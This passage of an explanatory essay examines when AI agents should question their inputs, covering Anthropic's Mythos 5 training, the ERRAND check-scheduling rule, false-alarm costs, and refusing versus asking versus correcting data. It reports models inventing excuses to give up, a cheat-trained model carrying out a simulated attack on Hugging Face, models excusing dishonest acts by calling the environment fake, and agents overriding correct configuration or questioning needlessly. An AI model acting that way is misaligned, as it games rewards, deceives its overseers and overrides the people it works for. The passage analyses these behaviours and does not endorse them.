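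Anthropic left these environments out of Mythos 5, which shows how commercial pressure can work against training a model to question its inputs. It had trained one version with early examples of the environments and one without. It worried that the environments made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. That version also asked fewer questions. Anthropic now calls removing the environments a mistake and thinks they were not particularly to blame for the laziness, but it gives no figures to support this. The worry was reasonable. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for milder forms of biased reasoning, 18.6% of the flagged episodes involved an invented excuse for giving up.

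Flawed training tasks can make a model less likely to question its inputs. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that let it cheat. The company found that this model carried out a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight of its production models never did. An impossible task that rewards only apparent success teaches a model to get round obstacles, including true information that it should stop.

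Anthropic suggests that a model trained in simulations may also lean towards assuming it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or program was fake, which was true because the training used mock websites. This behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have encouraged it consistently.

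### Deciding what is worth checking

Even an agent that could check anything would have to choose what to check, because checks use time that the task needs. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) treats this as a question of whether a check is worth the time it takes. Its method is a scheduling rule that runs alongside the model without training it, but the rule gives a precise account of what a trained agent ought to learn.

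Suppose an agent has a note that may be stale, with probability q. Using the note gains g if it is still true and loses l if it is not. A check that settles the matter is worth:

min(q × l, (1 − q) × g)

If an agent gains 10 by using a correct note and loses 90 by using a wrong one, checking the note is worth most, 9, when the agent has 10% doubt about it. At 1% doubt the check is worth only 0.9, because the note is probably fine. At 90% doubt it is worth 1, because the agent should stop using the note anyway. If making the check reduces the payoff by 2, it is worthwhile in only the 10% case.

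Wu and colleagues gave a small model 26 notes about a simulated world in which paths closed and settings changed without warning. Without checking the notes, the model succeeded on 85.8% of steps that relied on a true note and 6.3% of steps that relied on a note that had become false. Their rule for choosing checks weighs the value of each check against the resources it would use, and also uses whatever the agent observes while working. When both methods were allowed the same standard amount of checking, the rule beat a policy of checking eagerly by 10 percentage points.

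With no limit on spending, the rule used 11% of the agent's steps for checks. Eager checking used 70.7%, and its success rate was 4.5 percentage points lower than the rule's with a limit. This is good evidence that an agent can check too much. In real work, someone would have to estimate how quickly each fact changes and how much harm a mistake would do, and poor estimates would lead the agent to check the wrong facts.

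### Errors that leave no trace

Training cannot teach an agent to detect an error that changes nothing the agent can observe. A drone that has only its map cannot distinguish a false height of 120 m from a true one, so it must be equally likely to abstain in both cases. Training could make it abstain more often on all such heights, but each extra percentage point of errors caught would add a percentage point of false alarms on true heights of the same kind.

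Training can help an agent catch an error only if the agent has evidence of it or can find some. The models that recommended dead people could have discovered the deaths with one search, and training can help by teaching agents to make such searches. It can also help an agent combine clues it already has, such as the small size of a website and a plan to build a hundred resources for it. The drone that had only a map had no way to check it, so the designers have to add an altimeter.

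### The cost of false doubts

An agent that questions everything is useless, and even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long job. If an agent reads 200 correct values and has a 2% chance of wrongly questioning each one, it will raise four needless questions on average and has less than a 2% chance of raising none. At a rate of 0.1%, its chance of raising none is about 82%. Studies that report only how many errors an agent catches omit its false-alarm rate, which determines whether people will keep using the agent.

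An agent does not have to question all its inputs equally. A small doubt justifies a check when a mistake would do great harm, but the agent can ignore the same doubt when little harm would follow. For example, a coding agent could read an old wiki page without comment, but verify a line from it before relying on that line to delete a server. To teach this, training tasks must vary in how much harm a wrong value does, and most of them must contain correct data.

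### When the agent is the one that is wrong

An agent that overrides its configuration may replace a good value with a bad one. Mythos 5 doubted a correct date because its own knowledge was out of date. When errors are rare, most overrides can be mistakes. If one value in 1,000 is wrong, an agent that overrides 90% of the wrong values and 1% of the right ones will make about 11 mistaken overrides for every correct one.

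One safeguard is to let the agent depart from its configuration only in the cautious direction. A drone may climb if its altimeter suggests that the ground is higher than the map shows, but it may not descend if the altimeter suggests that the ground is lower. Likewise, a train could run slower than its listed limit but never faster. Under this rule, a mistaken override usually causes only a delay.

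The rule fails when neither option is safer. Hitomi's thruster coefficients had the wrong sign, and software that wrongly reversed a correct sign would have been just as dangerous. Caution can also do harm, as when a car brakes on a freeway for a closure that does not exist.

### Refusing, asking or correcting

An agent that doubts a value and cannot settle the matter itself has three main choices.

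| Response | If the data was right | If the data was wrong | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to act | The work does not get done | No harm from this action, but the record stays wrong | Stopping is safe and cheap |
| Ask a person | The person loses some time | The person can correct the record, if they have other evidence | There is time to wait |
| Correct the data unasked | A good record becomes a bad one for everybody who uses it | The repair is quick, if the new value is right | The agent has an independent measurement and the change is easy to undo |

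Asking a person is usually the best of these options when somebody is available, because it can lead to a repair without relying on the agent's judgement alone. But it works only if the person looks at the evidence. Before the Titan IV launch, an engineer reported the strange roll rates, and staff in Denver explained them away without asking to see the measurements. An agent's question should therefore include the two conflicting values, where each came from, and what the agent will do if nobody replies.

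Current training does little to encourage good questions. Song and colleagues rewarded only the exact words "I don't know", so a model earned no reward for asking for the missing number. Anthropic's penalty for unnecessary questions makes sense in principle, but the scoring software has to identify which questions are unnecessary. This is possible when the designers have planted the errors themselves. They could then reward a question about a value they had altered and penalise one about a value they had left alone.

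Correcting a shared record without asking is the riskiest choice, partly because it can erase the discrepancy that would have alerted someone else. An agent can often avoid this by using a different value for its own next action and leaving the record unchanged. If it must change the record, a sensible precaution is to follow the method of Wu and colleagues, which saves each correction as a new version and keeps the old one. When a note is only suspect, the method stops using it but keeps comparing it with what the agent observes, so the note can be used again if it turns out to be right.
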